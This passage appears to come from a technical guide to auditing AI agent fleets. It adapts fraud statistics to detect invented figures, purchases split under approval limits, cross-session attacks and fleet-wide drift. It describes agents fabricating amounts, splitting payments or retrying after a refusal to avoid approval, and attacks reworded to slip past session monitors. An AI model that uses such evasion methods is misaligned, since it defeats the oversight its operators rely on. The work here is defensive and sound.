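The calculations so far assume that the first digits of invented numbers are evenly spread. An agent might invent an amount because a receipt is missing or a tool has failed, and a language model may choose different digits than a person would. The closest evidence comes from studies of numbers that models produced in other tasks.

Models learn from text in which small digits are common. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that digits in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text closely followed Benford's law. They then gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problems, over 1,000 of each, chosen so that the digits 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers. The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, ones often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and there were too few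 eights and nines. When an answer was wrong, the first wrong digit was even more likely to be small, and its distribution came close to Benford's law.

To test whether this habit causes mistakes, Shao and colleagues switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favored the digit 1. The models then wrote 1 less often, and between 0.2% and 5% of all answers changed from wrong to right, depending on the model and task. Other answers became wrong, so overall accuracy barely changed. The habit therefore plausibly causes some errors, but switching off these neurons is not a way to fix them.

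This preference for small digits could weaken first-digit tests by bringing invented amounts closer to Benford's law. A last-digit test is more likely to catch them, since the last digits of genuine amounts should be uniform. But the effect is small. If 12% of last digits were ones instead of 10%, an auditor would need about 860 numbers for an even chance of detecting the excess at the 5% significance level. Shao and colleagues also counted digits in every position, not just the first or last, and tested only small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Agents today run on much stronger models and often calculate with code, so they probably make fewer such errors.

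Instructions partly determine whether invented data have a realistic spread of sizes. Luxembourg School of Business' *Can AI Invent Realistic Data?*, from June 2026, summarizes a study in which GPT-4o invented city populations, website visits and company figures, in data sets of 1,000 rows with five repetitions each. When asked simply for realistic data, GPT-4o produced a few very large values and many small ones, as in real data. The power-law exponents, which describe how quickly large values become rare, were about 1.63 to 1.68. When researchers explicitly asked for a power law, the exponents rose to between 3 and 5, which meant too few very large values. The website visits also clustered in steps.

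The study didn't test digits, and numbers with a realistic spread don't necessarily follow Benford's law. If the minimum value is a power of ten and the probability density follows a pure power law, 47% of values have 1 as their first digit at an exponent of 1.65, and 76% do at an exponent of 3. With enough numbers, both distributions would fail a Benford test. GPT-4o's data were messier than this, so the actual shares could differ.

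A model can also invent numbers by drawing evenly from a range. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, GPT-4o made up 6,166 surgical patients. Their hospital stays ranged from 12 to 299.9 hours and averaged 154.8, and their ages ranged from 18 to 89 and averaged 53.5. Both averages are almost exactly at the midpoint, which suggests even draws. If so, about 38% of the hospital stays would start with the digit 2, compared with 17.6% under Benford's law. Real hospital stays might not follow the law either, so a comparison with real patients would be more convincing. Someone who knows Benford's law can also tell a model to make its numbers follow it.

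### Repeated values

Models overuse certain numbers, and this may be easier to detect than unusual first digits. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) reports on 75,600 requests to six models for a random number between 1 and 5, 1 and 10, or 1 and 100. The requests covered seven languages and six settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. The models mostly chose 3 from the smallest range and 7 from the middle one. GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose 7 about 80% of the time. From 1 to 100, the most common answers were 37, 42, 47 and 73. The models rarely chose numbers at the ends of the range and almost never chose 1, although Gemini often chose 1 in Japanese.

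This pattern differs from the preference for small digits in *Benford's Curse*, probably because the task was different. Models that make arithmetic mistakes seem to fall back on common digits, whereas models asked for a random number imitate what people consider random. Therefore, no single digit pattern identifies invented numbers.

An auditor can use the finding that models repeat the same values in separate requests. Suppose 500 copies of an expense agent each have to fill in a few missing taxi fares under $100. If they behaved like the models in this experiment, fares of $37, $47 and $73 would recur across unconnected sessions. Few sessions would contain a repeat, so the auditor would need to count identical amounts across the fleet to see the pattern. Too many of the whole-dollar amounts would also end in 7 or 3. Real fixed fares create repeats too, so the auditor should compare the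 counts with the fleet's history. How far the result applies to expense agents is uncertain, because a model may choose differently when asked for a plausible fare than when asked for a random number.

In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) found repetition in a more realistic setting. They had GPT-4o write fake research papers about language processing, with tables of results for experiments that never took place. After filtering, they compared 976 fake papers with 1,012 papers by human researchers. The most common value made up 20% of the numbers in an average fake table, compared with 11% in a real one. The fake numbers also had fewer decimal places, with an average of 1.0 instead of 1.6. In the fake tables, 42% of columns rose or fell steadily from top to bottom, compared with 19% in the real ones.

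### Numbers that should agree

Consistency tests check whether related numbers fit together, such as whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is possible for the number of cases. Unlike Benford's law, this test can expose a single invented figure. If an agent reports an average rating of 3.47 from 20 customers who gave whole-number scores, the scores would have to add up to 69.4, which is impossible.

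In *TAB-AUDIT*, invented numbers had fewer of the relationships found in real results. On average, about 50% of the rows in real tables contained a number equal to the difference between two others, such as an improvement over an earlier system, compared with 24% in GPT-4o's tables. But a model can easily produce numbers that fit a well-known rule. All 6,166 of the invented surgical patients had a body mass index that matched their height and weight. Models can reproduce looser relationships too. In *LLMs Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity* (2025), they generated city data that followed a known scaling law. GPT-4o did best, but as the title indicates, the data lacked some of the complexity of real cities.

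Consistency tests are better at catching careless invention than at confirming that numbers are real. An agent that calculates totals with code will pass any check of its arithmetic, even if it made up every line of the invoice. The auditor can make the test harder to pass by comparing the ledger with facts the agent didn't supply, such as the distance of a taxi ride or the weight of a delivery.

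Combining many weak signals works better than any one test, at least on the model that supplied the examples. Huang and colleagues trained a detector on the digits, repetition, consistency and layout of the tables, and on how predictable the tables were to another language model. It caught 93% of GPT-4o's fake papers while flagging about 5% of the real ones. It caught only 22% of the fake papers by GPT-5.2, a newer model, at the same false-positive rate. After a fleet changes models, its auditor would need fresh examples of numbers that the new model invented.

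A ledger would also offer fewer clues than a research paper. Table layout, such as the number of rows and columns, was enough to catch 85% of GPT-4o's papers at a false-positive rate of about 5%. Digits and decimal places alone caught 70%. In a ledger, the auditor sets the columns in advance, so an agent that invents payments leaves no unusual layout.

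## Finding work split to stay under a limit

Someone who splits a large purchase into smaller ones doesn't have to invent any numbers, so digit analysis may not detect it. Auditors can look for splitting more directly with two tests. A bunching test checks whether too many values lie just below a limit. A totals test adds up related actions over a period and compares the sum with the limit.

Each test can catch cases that the other misses. Suppose an agent that may spend up to $500 without approval splits a $1,500 purchase into five payments of $300. A bunching test would miss them because none is close to $500, but a test of totals could catch them because they add up to three times the limit. If the agent instead paid $480 to each of three vendors in three different weeks, no total would stand out, but a bunching test could still detect the pattern once the agent had repeated it often enough.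 Banks use both kinds of filter, but the examples of spending agents below are made up.

### Too many values just below a limit

The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, describes reports that list cash transactions in a range such as $7,000 to $10,000. Legitimate transactions fall in that range too, so the auditor needs to know how many to expect.

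One way to estimate this is to draw a smooth curve through the counts further from the limit. The table shows a fleet whose agents need approval for purchases over $500.

| Payment | Expected from the curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| $350–$399 | 900 | 905 |
| $400–$449 | 810 | 802 |
| $450–$499 | 730 | 1,130 |
| $500–$549 | 660 | 400 |
| $550–$599 | 590 | 585 |

There are 400 more payments than expected just below the limit and 260 fewer than expected just above it. The shortfall above the limit suggests that the limit changed what the agents bought, but they may not have split any purchases. An agent that picks a $480 chair over a $520 one to avoid waiting for approval produces the same pattern, and the company may be happy with that.

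A smooth curve also fails as a standard if many products cost $499. The fleet's clean history is then a better one, as in digit analysis. The auditor can also look at agents with a $1,000 limit. If they make as many $499 payments, prices are the likely cause. If the company raises the limit to $750, deliberate bunching should move to just below $750, while payments that reflect prices should stay at $499.

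An entity's own history can be a misleading baseline, though. FFIEC gives the example of a check-cashing business that deposits large sums of cash, when such businesses normally withdraw cash to pay their customers. The deposits might be consistent with the business's own past and still look unusual next to those of similar businesses.

Now suppose that 2% of payments in the fleet normally fall between $450 and $499. One agent has made 200 payments, so the auditor expects four in this band, but finds 14. A Poisson model gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a known average rate. With an average of 4, the probability of 14 or more is

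P(X ≥ 14) = 1 − the sum of e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k! for k from 0 to 13 ≈ 0.00008.

That is about 8 in 100,000, so among 10,000 honest agents, about one would look this bad by chance. The auditor therefore has to allow for the number of agents tested. Real payments are also less independent than the model assumes. An agent that reorders the same $470 printer cartridges every few days could reach 14 without splitting anything.

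The number of payments also matters. If the agent had made only 50, the auditor would expect one in the band. Four would be four times the expected number, just as 16 out of 200 is, but about 1.9% of honest agents would have four or more.

### Choosing the band

The band should be wide enough to include most of the split payments but still leave out most of the others. The next table applies three bands to the same 200 payments.

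| Band | Normal share | Expected | Found | Probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $490–$499 | 0.4% | 0.8 | 5 | 1 in 700 |
| $450–$499 | 2% | 4 | 14 | 1 in 13,000 |
| $300–$499 | 15% | 30 | 39 | 1 in 15 |

The narrowest band misses nine of the 14 suspicious payments, and the widest includes so many ordinary payments that the suspicious ones are hard to pick out. FFIEC's example covers the top 30% of the range below the limit, which would be $350 to $500 here. The best width depends on how close the split payments come to the limit, which an auditor can estimate from past cases. The auditor should choose the band before looking at the agent's payments, as with the test statistic in digit analysis, because trying several would produce more false alarms.

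Even with a well-chosen band, an auditor can't tell why the payments are there. In FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), US regulators told banks that they don't have to report transactions as suspicious just because they are near $10,000. For a report to be required, the bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer meant to avoid the reporting rules.

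### Adding up payments over a window

The US rule on same-day cash deposits applies to their total. The eCFR text requires a bank to combine a person's transactions at all its domestic branches and to count deposits made at night or over a weekend toward the next business day. A customer therefore can't stay under the limit by depositing $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Sunday, provided the bank knows that both deposits are for the same person.

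For the agent with 14 payments between $450 and $499, the auditor can add up the payments to each vendor on each day.

| Day | Vendor | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | 71 | $480, $475, $490 | $1,445 |
| March 9 | 71 | $495, $495 | $990 |
| March 12 | 204 | $460, $485, $470, $465 | $1,880 |
| March 20 | 71 | $490, $480, $485 | $1,455 |
| March 27 | 204 | $498, $452 | $950 |

All five totals are above $500, so each would have needed approval as a single purchase. An honest agent that reached 14 by chance would probably have paid different vendors or paid on different days.

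A rough calculation shows how unusual this grouping is. If the agent spread its 200 payments evenly over 40 vendors and 20 working days, any two payments would have a 1 in 800 chance of sharing both vendor and day. Fourteen payments form 91 pairs, so the auditor would expect about 0.1 matching pairs, but the table contains 14 matching pairs. If half of the agent's payments normally went to one vendor, the expected number would rise to about 1.2, still far below 14.

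The payments may still have an innocent explanation. Three departments may have ordered from the same vendor that morning, the vendor may send a separate invoice for each delivery, or the logging software may have written a payment twice. The ledger can help rule these out. If all three payments on March 3 trace back to one request for office chairs, the agent probably split the purchase. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had first tried to pay $1,445, been refused, and made the three smaller payments two minutes later. That would show the company that its limit doesn't work, but it wouldn't prove that the agent meant to avoid oversight, since the agent may have treated the refusal as a technical error and looked for another way to finish the task.

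### Choosing the window

People can avoid a limit that applies to a single day by waiting until the next. FFIEC warns that a filter triggered only by more than $10,000 in cash in a day can miss structuring. It suggests also looking for smaller transactions that add up over a longer period, such as $3,000 deposits that reach $30,000 in 15 days. For cashier's checks and money orders, which people can also use to split up cash, it recommends reviewing periods of 30, 60 or 90 days. According to a 2006 penalty quoted in webinar slides from the accounting firm CLA, Foster Bank kept a log of large cash transactions to find structuring, but managers couldn't use it to evaluate a customer's total activity over several days.

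Agents also work around the clock, so the boundary between days matters more than it does for a bank branch. A $480 payment at 11:50 p.m. and another at 12:10 a.m. fall on different dates, but a rolling window, which covers the 24 hours up to each payment, would combine them.

A longer window catches splitting that is spread over more time, but it also adds up more unrelated work. If the agent's 200 monthly payments average $120 and go to 40 vendors, the average vendor receives $600 a month. Most vendors might then exceed the $500 limit without any splitting, so the auditor should compare short-window totals with the limit and monthly totals with what the fleet normally pays that vendor in a month. The longest useful window depends on how long the person splitting the work could wait to finish. Someone who needs office chairs might wait a week, while someone copying a customer database could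 take months if the records change slowly.

The auditor also has to decide which payments to group together. Grouping by vendor misses a purchase split between two shops, but grouping by the original request would catch it. Banks face the same question when one person owns several businesses. FinCEN has ruled that common ownership alone doesn't require a bank to add up the cash transactions of separately incorporated businesses, because that depends on all the circumstances.

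### Limits on records, files and suspicion

Both tests also work for limits that have nothing to do with money, as in these constructed examples.

| Limit | Possible bunching | What to add up |
|---|---|---|
| 500 records per session | Many sessions that retrieve 450 to 499 | Different records retrieved by one customer in a week |
| A security scan of uploads over 10 MB | Many uploads of 9 MB | Megabytes sent to one destination in a day |
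| Approval for emails to more than 50 people | Many emails to 45 to 50 people | Different people who received the same message in a day |
| An alarm at a suspicion score of 0.8 | Many sessions that score 0.70 to 0.79 | No obvious total |

Bunching near a limit is weaker evidence of splitting in agents' work than in payments. Ordinary software often retrieves as many records at a time as the limit allows, to make fewer requests, and it may cut every large file into equal pieces. Totals are more informative, as long as the auditor counts each record or person only once, because an agent that retrieves the same 450 records every morning hasn't copied anything new since the first day.

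Suspicion scores are harder to add up usefully because the total mostly reflects how many sessions a customer runs. A harmless customer with 1,000 sessions that each score 0.1 would total 100, while an attacker with ten sessions that each score 0.7 would total 7. The auditor needs to add up something closer to the harm.

### Training runs split to avoid reporting

Governments have considered limits on computing power too. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs. A developer could try to avoid such a rule by dividing one training run into several smaller ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring, after the financial term, and describe three forms:

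- A developer trains the model in stages, each on a different cloud account or with a different provider.
- Several accounts train copies of the model at the same time and regularly exchange updates.
- The developer disguises training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

Seferis and Fist propose a remedy that relies on cloud providers, who already record which hardware each customer uses, for how long, and how much data moves between machines. Providers can do this without reading the customer's code or data. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support training at this scale, that providers know who their customers are, and that they will share information about large jobs with each other or a regulator. They acknowledge that such sharing is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political.

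The method first labels each job by comparing its total operations, operations per second and the data rate between its machines with a threshold for each. A job that reaches all three thresholds is labeled training, and one that reaches any of them is labeled potential training. The threshold for total operations is about 10²⁴, a hundredth of the reporting limit, so that the method doesn't discard the pieces of a split job before adding them up. For a $500 spending limit, the same ratio would mean ignoring only payments under $5.

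The method then adds up each customer's possible training jobs over every time interval. It combines jobs that follow one another, jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, and mixtures of the two. An inspector reviews the customer if the total reaches the reporting limit or if the average computing speed is too high. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so that training a leading model below it would take at least three to four years. Completing 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second. They expect developers to want a model within 18 months, so a slower run would probably be out of date before it finished.

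Disguising a training job does little to defeat this method, because a developer can add fake internet traffic but can't remove the calculations that training requires. The method is weakest when the separate parts of a training run hardly communicate, because it then provides no basis for combining jobs that run at the same time. Experiments cited by Seferis and Fist reduced communication about 500-fold, but with models of no more than a billion parameters and four servers. Seferis and Fist argue that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave detectable traffic in a leading model's training run, and that the exchanges would occur at regular intervals. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to what decentralized training can do in late 2026.

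Seferis and Fist didn't test the method on data, so its recall and false-positive rate are unknown. They prefer too many inspections to too few, which is reasonable when only a few companies can afford such training. An auditor with 10,000 agents could not inspect as readily. The limit would also need regular revision. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After two years, a developer could reach the same ability with about a ninth of the original operations, and so could stay below an unchanged limit without splitting the work.

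### Adding up what each user has obtained

Monitors that read one session at a time often miss harmful tasks split across sessions. To catch these tasks, Isak and Dressman propose Magnet, a detector that keeps a running inventory of the harmful capabilities each user has obtained. A capability here is something the agent has produced, such as a form that collects passwords.

Experts first divide each known type of attack into the capabilities it requires. A language model then reads the agent's outputs from each session, without the user's messages, and marks each capability as present or absent. Magnet combines these marks across the user's sessions and flags the user once they have a set share of the capabilities needed for any one attack. Repeated capabilities and harmless sessions don't raise that share. If an attack needs five capabilities and a user obtains the first, the third and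 the first again in three separate sessions, Magnet counts two of the five.

Leaving out the user's messages makes the detector harder to fool with a false explanation, such as a claim that a login page is for a student project. The page is the same whether or not the claim is true.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately, and the other picked the 20 messages from all of a user's sessions that most resembled known attacks and judged them together. All three used the same language model for their judgments. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

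| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| 20 selected messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 95.5% (calculated from the other two figures) | 75.0% | 84.0% |

These percentages match a test with 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. Magnet would then have caught 126 attacks, compared with 121 for the 20 selected messages and 75 for judging each session alone. A difference of five attacks is too small to show that an inventory works better than a selection of messages.

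Magnet would also have flagged six of the 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. If 1% of real users were attackers, about 17.5% of its alerts would be correct. Magnet might do worse with customers whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as a web agency that builds login pages and writes password-reset emails. The researchers took the harmless scenarios from public ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts, and didn't choose them to represent such customers.

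In another experiment, Isak and Dressman diluted the attacks with growing numbers of harmless sessions. The F1 scores of all three detectors stayed roughly level, although according to the paper's introduction, the detector with 20 selected messages lost accuracy. For each of 100 sampled attacks, they also duplicated the messages from one session up to 25 times. The table shows how recall changed.

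| Copies | 20 selected messages | Magnet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

When a detector has only 20 places, copies of one message can crowd out other evidence. This would explain the sharp drop between 15 and 20 copies, because 20 copies fill every place. Removing exact duplicates first might prevent this, though reworded copies would be harder to find. Copies can't remove a capability from Magnet's inventory, but its recall still fell from 73% to 62% before recovering slightly, probably because the language model marked the sessions inconsistently. Small differences in these figures therefore probably mean little.

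Magnet follows only one user ID at a time and recognizes only attacks that experts have already divided into parts. An inventory that never shrinks also has no time window, so a customer of three years has had far more opportunity to innocently collect a set of capabilities than a customer of three weeks. The auditor could delete each entry after, say, 90 days, but would then miss attackers who take longer.

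### A benchmark for attacks spread over sessions

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, April 2026) introduced a public benchmark of 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless scenarios and 14 harder cases that are harmless but resemble attacks. The scenarios are synthetic and involve seven kinds of agent, such as a customer-support agent and a financial adviser, each with written rules that determine what counts as a violation. They contain about 1,100 sessions in total, but only 109 messages belong to an attack. In a second version of the same scenarios, a language model reworded the attacks so that single sessions look less suspicious.

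All three detectors used Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session separately and flagged a scenario if any session looked like a violation. Another read the full log of users' messages at once. The third read a shortlist of up to 50 entries, chosen for how unusual they were.

| Detector | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Reworded attacks caught (of 26) | False alarms, ordinary cases (of 14) | False alarms, look-alikes (of 14) |
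|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Shortlist of 50 | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The single-session detector, which judged each session alone, caught all of the original attacks but also flagged most of the look-alikes. After the rewording, it flagged no sessions in 12 of the attacks. The full-log detector found five of those 12 but missed six others that the single-session detector still caught, probably because a few suspicious messages were hard to pick out among many ordinary ones. The logs took up at most 15% of the text the model could read at once, so a larger capacity wouldn't have solved the problem.

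The shortlist did best on the reworded attacks, but the test was small. The 95% confidence interval for recall is about 54 to 86% for detecting 19 of 26 attacks, and about 32 to 68% for detecting 13. Azarafrooz advises treating all the figures as rough indications and notes that the instructions given to the detectors were first drafts. The benchmark's overall score ranks the full log above the shortlist, but it includes a measure of running cost on which the full log automatically gets full marks.

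In half of the look-alikes, a long series of routine approvals ends with one more request. In the other half, agents working in parallel each receive part of an instruction, and the parts seem coordinated only when someone reads them together. Companies use fleets to divide work in this way, so a detector that flags three of 14 such cases could produce many false alarms.

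## Comparing each agent with its peers

Tests for splitting need a limit that somebody might be avoiding, and often there isn't one. For example, no rule limits how many outside network calls an invoice agent may make. But if most invoice agents make three per task and one makes 12, an auditor would want to know why. Fraud investigators call this comparison peer-group analysis.

*Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) reviews methods used by banks and phone companies. It describes fraud tests as comparing an entity's behavior with an expected value, which can come from similar entities or from the entity's own past. The tests produce a suspicion score, which investigators use to decide where to look first.

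### Choosing features and peers

The auditor starts by choosing features, which are numbers that describe how each agent behaves, such as outside network calls per task, the share of tool calls that fail, and the average payment. An illustration in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* uses response time, error rate and the share of cases that support agents pass to specialists. Rates usually work better than totals, which mostly reflect how busy an agent is.

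Next, the auditor groups agents by task, tools and type of customer. Suppose a fleet has 400 invoice agents that make about three outside calls per task and 600 research agents that make about 12. An invoice agent that makes 12 calls per task looks typical of the whole fleet but very unusual among invoice agents.

The groups should depend on things that the audited agents can't change. In *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022) had to group hospitals that bill Medicare, the US insurance program for older and disabled people. Hospitals choose the billing codes that determine their payments, so if they were grouped by those codes, a hospital that exaggerates its patients' illnesses could end up in a group of expensive hospitals. Shekhar and colleagues therefore grouped hospitals by the parts of the body they treat and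 by their patients' chronic conditions before comparing the codes.

For the same reason, an auditor should group agents by the tools they have permission to use, not the tools they used. Otherwise a hijacked invoice agent that starts browsing the web might be grouped with the research agents, for which browsing is normal.

### Scoring one feature

The auditor then scores each agent against its group:

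score = (agent's value − group median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

To find the median absolute deviation, the auditor measures how far each member is from the group's median and takes the median of those distances. It is different from the mean absolute deviation used in digit analysis. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the values follow a bell curve.

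Suppose 11 invoice agents average 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 12 outside calls per task. The median is 3 and the median absolute deviation is 1, so the last agent scores (12 − 3) / 1.4826, or about 6.1. It would score only 2.8 using the mean and standard deviation, because its own 12 calls raise both. No agent in a group of 11 could score above 3.02 by that method, however many calls it made. The median-based score remains reliable as long as most of the group behaves normally.

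This formula can fail for agents because they are so alike. If six of the 11 made exactly three calls per task, the median absolute deviation would be zero and the auditor couldn't divide by it. The auditor can solve this by setting a minimum spread based on the group's history.

New agents also cause errors because they have completed few tasks. If the number of calls per task has a standard deviation of 4, an agent's average has a standard error of 2 over four tasks and 0.2 over 400. Agents with few tasks will therefore fill the top of the ranking by chance, unless the auditor requires a minimum number of tasks.

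Repeating the comparison every week helps distinguish chance results from consistent behavior. An agent that scores 2.5 for eight weeks in a row is probably different from its peers, but it may just have an unusual customer, in which case it belongs in another group.

### Scoring several features at once

An agent can look normal on every feature and still combine them strangely. The Mahalanobis distance measures this. If x is the list of an agent's feature values, μ the list of group averages and C the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they move together, the distance is

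D = √((x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)).

For example, agents that make more tool calls usually take longer. Suppose the correlation between the two features is 0.9. One agent is two standard deviations above average on both. Its distance is about 2.1, which is unremarkable because long tasks need many calls. A second agent is two standard deviations above average on calls and two below on time. Its distance is about 8.9, although neither value alone is more extreme than the first agent's. It might be skipping a check that its peers wait for.

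The method needs enough agents to estimate the covariance matrix. With 20 features and 15 agents, the matrix has no inverse, so the formula doesn't work. Misbehaving peers can also inflate the estimated spread and hide each other. Weston, Adams and colleagues (2007) dealt with this in *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis* by keeping only the 75% of each group's members that were closest to their own peers.

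### Comparing an agent with its own past

Break-point analysis compares an entity's recent behavior with its earlier behavior. Bolton and Hand note that a customer's total card spending often rises in a nearly straight line, so a sudden jump or a change of slope is worth investigating.

Suppose an agent averaged three outside calls over 200 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2, and then averaged five over its next 25 tasks. The auditor divides the change by its standard error:

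(5 − 3) / (2 × √(1/25 + 1/200)) ≈ 4.7

That is a large break, but the same agent's peer score would be only about 1.3, since five calls is not unusual for the group. An agent that has made 12 calls per task since its first day has a high peer score but no break, so the auditor needs both tests.

If the auditor tries every possible date for the break and keeps the one that gives the largest result, 4.7 is weaker evidence of a change. Methods that run continuously allow for this. A cumulative-sum test adds up how far each day's figure exceeds the usual level plus an allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative. Suppose an agent runs one standard deviation above its usual daily level and the allowance is half a standard deviation. The sum grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches an alarm limit of 5 after about ten days. A lower limit would shorten the delay but cause more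 false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model's successive outputs often depend on each other, so tests that assume independent data may need adjusting.

### Evidence from cards and hospitals

Weston and colleagues tested peer groups on four months of real card transactions from about 4,000 British accounts. They used the first three months, which were free of fraud, to find accounts that behaved alike. In the last month, criminals defrauded 6% of the accounts. Every night that month, the researchers compared each account with its 100 closest active peers on three features from the past seven days: the average amount spent, the number of transactions, and how varied the types of shop were.

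Weston and colleagues also ran the test with all other accounts as the peer group, to check whether small groups added anything. They concluded that peer groups can find frauds that don't stand out in the whole population. They report their results as curves and don't give a single detection rate. They also caution that some accounts have no good peers, and propose measuring how closely a group has followed an account before relying on the group.

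The test was easier than real monitoring because it included only accounts with more than 80 transactions and fraud was far more common than usual. Bolton and Hand cite an estimate that 0.04% of active card accounts are fraudulent in a given month, about 1/150 of the rate in this sample.

Shekhar and colleagues analyzed a larger set of 11.2 million hospital stays that 7,661 providers billed to Medicare in 2017. They treated two hospitals as peers if their similarity was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and left out hospitals with fewer than five peers. For each remaining hospital, they calculated how much more it charged per stay because it used different billing codes than its peers.

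They then checked the ranking against hospitals that the US Department of Justice had named in press releases about fraud. The peer ranking did only about as well as ranking hospitals by their average bill. A combination of eight rankings, two of them based on peers, did much better: 21 of its top 50 hospitals had been named, compared with one in 20 hospitals nationally.

This supports using peer comparison as one signal among several. However, the list is a rough standard because it omits undiscovered fraud, and a hospital's legal trouble may be unrelated to why it ranked high. For the top-ranked hospital, Shekhar and colleagues say the evidence did not directly match the reasons for its settlements. The peer ranking has a practical advantage over average bills because it shows an investigator which codes account for the extra cost.

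### When the whole fleet shifts

Hospitals and cardholders make their own decisions, but copies of one model can all change on the same day, and peer scores can miss a change that all the agents share. Suppose an update adds six outside calls per task to every invoice agent. The median rises from 3 to 9, and the agent that used to make 12 calls now makes 18, so its score, (18 − 9) / 1.4826, is still 6.1. The other scores don't change either. Tripling every agent's calls would also leave the scores unchanged, because the spread would triple too. A new prompt can have the same effect, as can a habit of cheating that spreads from agent to agent.

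To detect such a shift, the auditor needs a standard outside the current fleet.

| Remedy | What the auditor compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference version | Old and new versions on current work | Misses errors that the old version already made |
| Replay | Old and new versions on the same stored tasks | The stored tasks may not trigger the new problem |
| Break-point test on the fleet | The fleet's average now and in the past | Can't tell a change in the agents from a change in their work |

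**Frozen reference.** The company could keep 50 of its 1,000 agents on the old version and assign tasks to both groups at random. If the updated agents average nine calls and the old ones still average three, the update is the likely cause. If both groups average nine, the work has probably changed, perhaps because a supplier redesigned its website. This only works while the model's developer still offers the old version, and the company has to keep running 50 outdated agents.

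Replaying identical tasks through both versions of an agent removes differences in the work. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes measuring drift as the share of test requests for which the new version chooses a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person. A change may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies which requests to inspect.

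A model can respond differently to the same request, so some outcomes will differ even if nothing has changed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends repeated runs to measure how much variation is normal. If two runs of the old version differ on 40 of 1,000 tasks, and a run of the old version differs from a run of the new one on 90, the auditor should try to explain the extra 50.

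*RADE* also points out that its measure misses changes within one type of outcome. If an insurance agent starts settling claims for $60 too little, the measured drift could be zero because the claims are still settled. The auditor should compare the amounts as well, and replay makes small changes much easier to detect. Suppose settlements have a standard deviation of $2,000. Comparing 500 claims settled by the old version with 500 different ones settled by the new version gives a standard error of about $126, which is too large to detect a $60 change reliably. If both versions settle the same 500 claims and their differences have a standard deviation of $300, the standard error falls to about $13.

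OpenAI uses replay to forecast how chat models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues keep the earlier part of a past conversation and have the new model write the next response. In one study, OpenAI did this with about 100,000 public conversations and five models, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of unwanted behavior with estimates from real traffic.

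Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because each action depends on the result of the one before. If the new version of an agent opens a different file than the old one did, the stored results no longer apply, and the auditor needs a simulated environment to continue. Stored tasks can also miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

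Break-point tests on the fleet need neither an old model nor stored tasks, but the auditor has to choose which past period to compare against. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked each other 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed over time. With a fixed baseline from an early period, the monitor repeatedly raised alarms as the agents learned new answers. A rolling baseline of the latest 200 rounds avoided most of these false alarms.

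But a rolling baseline also adapts to harmful changes. Helm and colleagues prove that after a sudden, lasting shift, the alarm rate returns to normal once the baseline contains only data from after the shift. With a 30-day baseline, an auditor would have 30 days to notice that the fleet had gone from three calls to nine. A gradual enough change might never raise an alarm. The proof assumes that observations are independent, which Helm and colleagues say isn't true in practice, but the problem doesn't depend on that assumption.

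It therefore makes sense to run both baselines and have a person approve each reset of the fixed one. An auditor who knows the date of an update can also test for a break on that date, which avoids the problem of searching for a break whose date is unknown.

### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand observations

A large fleet seems to make break-point tests extremely sensitive, since averages over many agents should barely move by chance. But copies of one model share instructions, tools and weaknesses, and a slow website can affect all of them on the same morning. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, then n agents carry as much information about their average as this number of independent ones:

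effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

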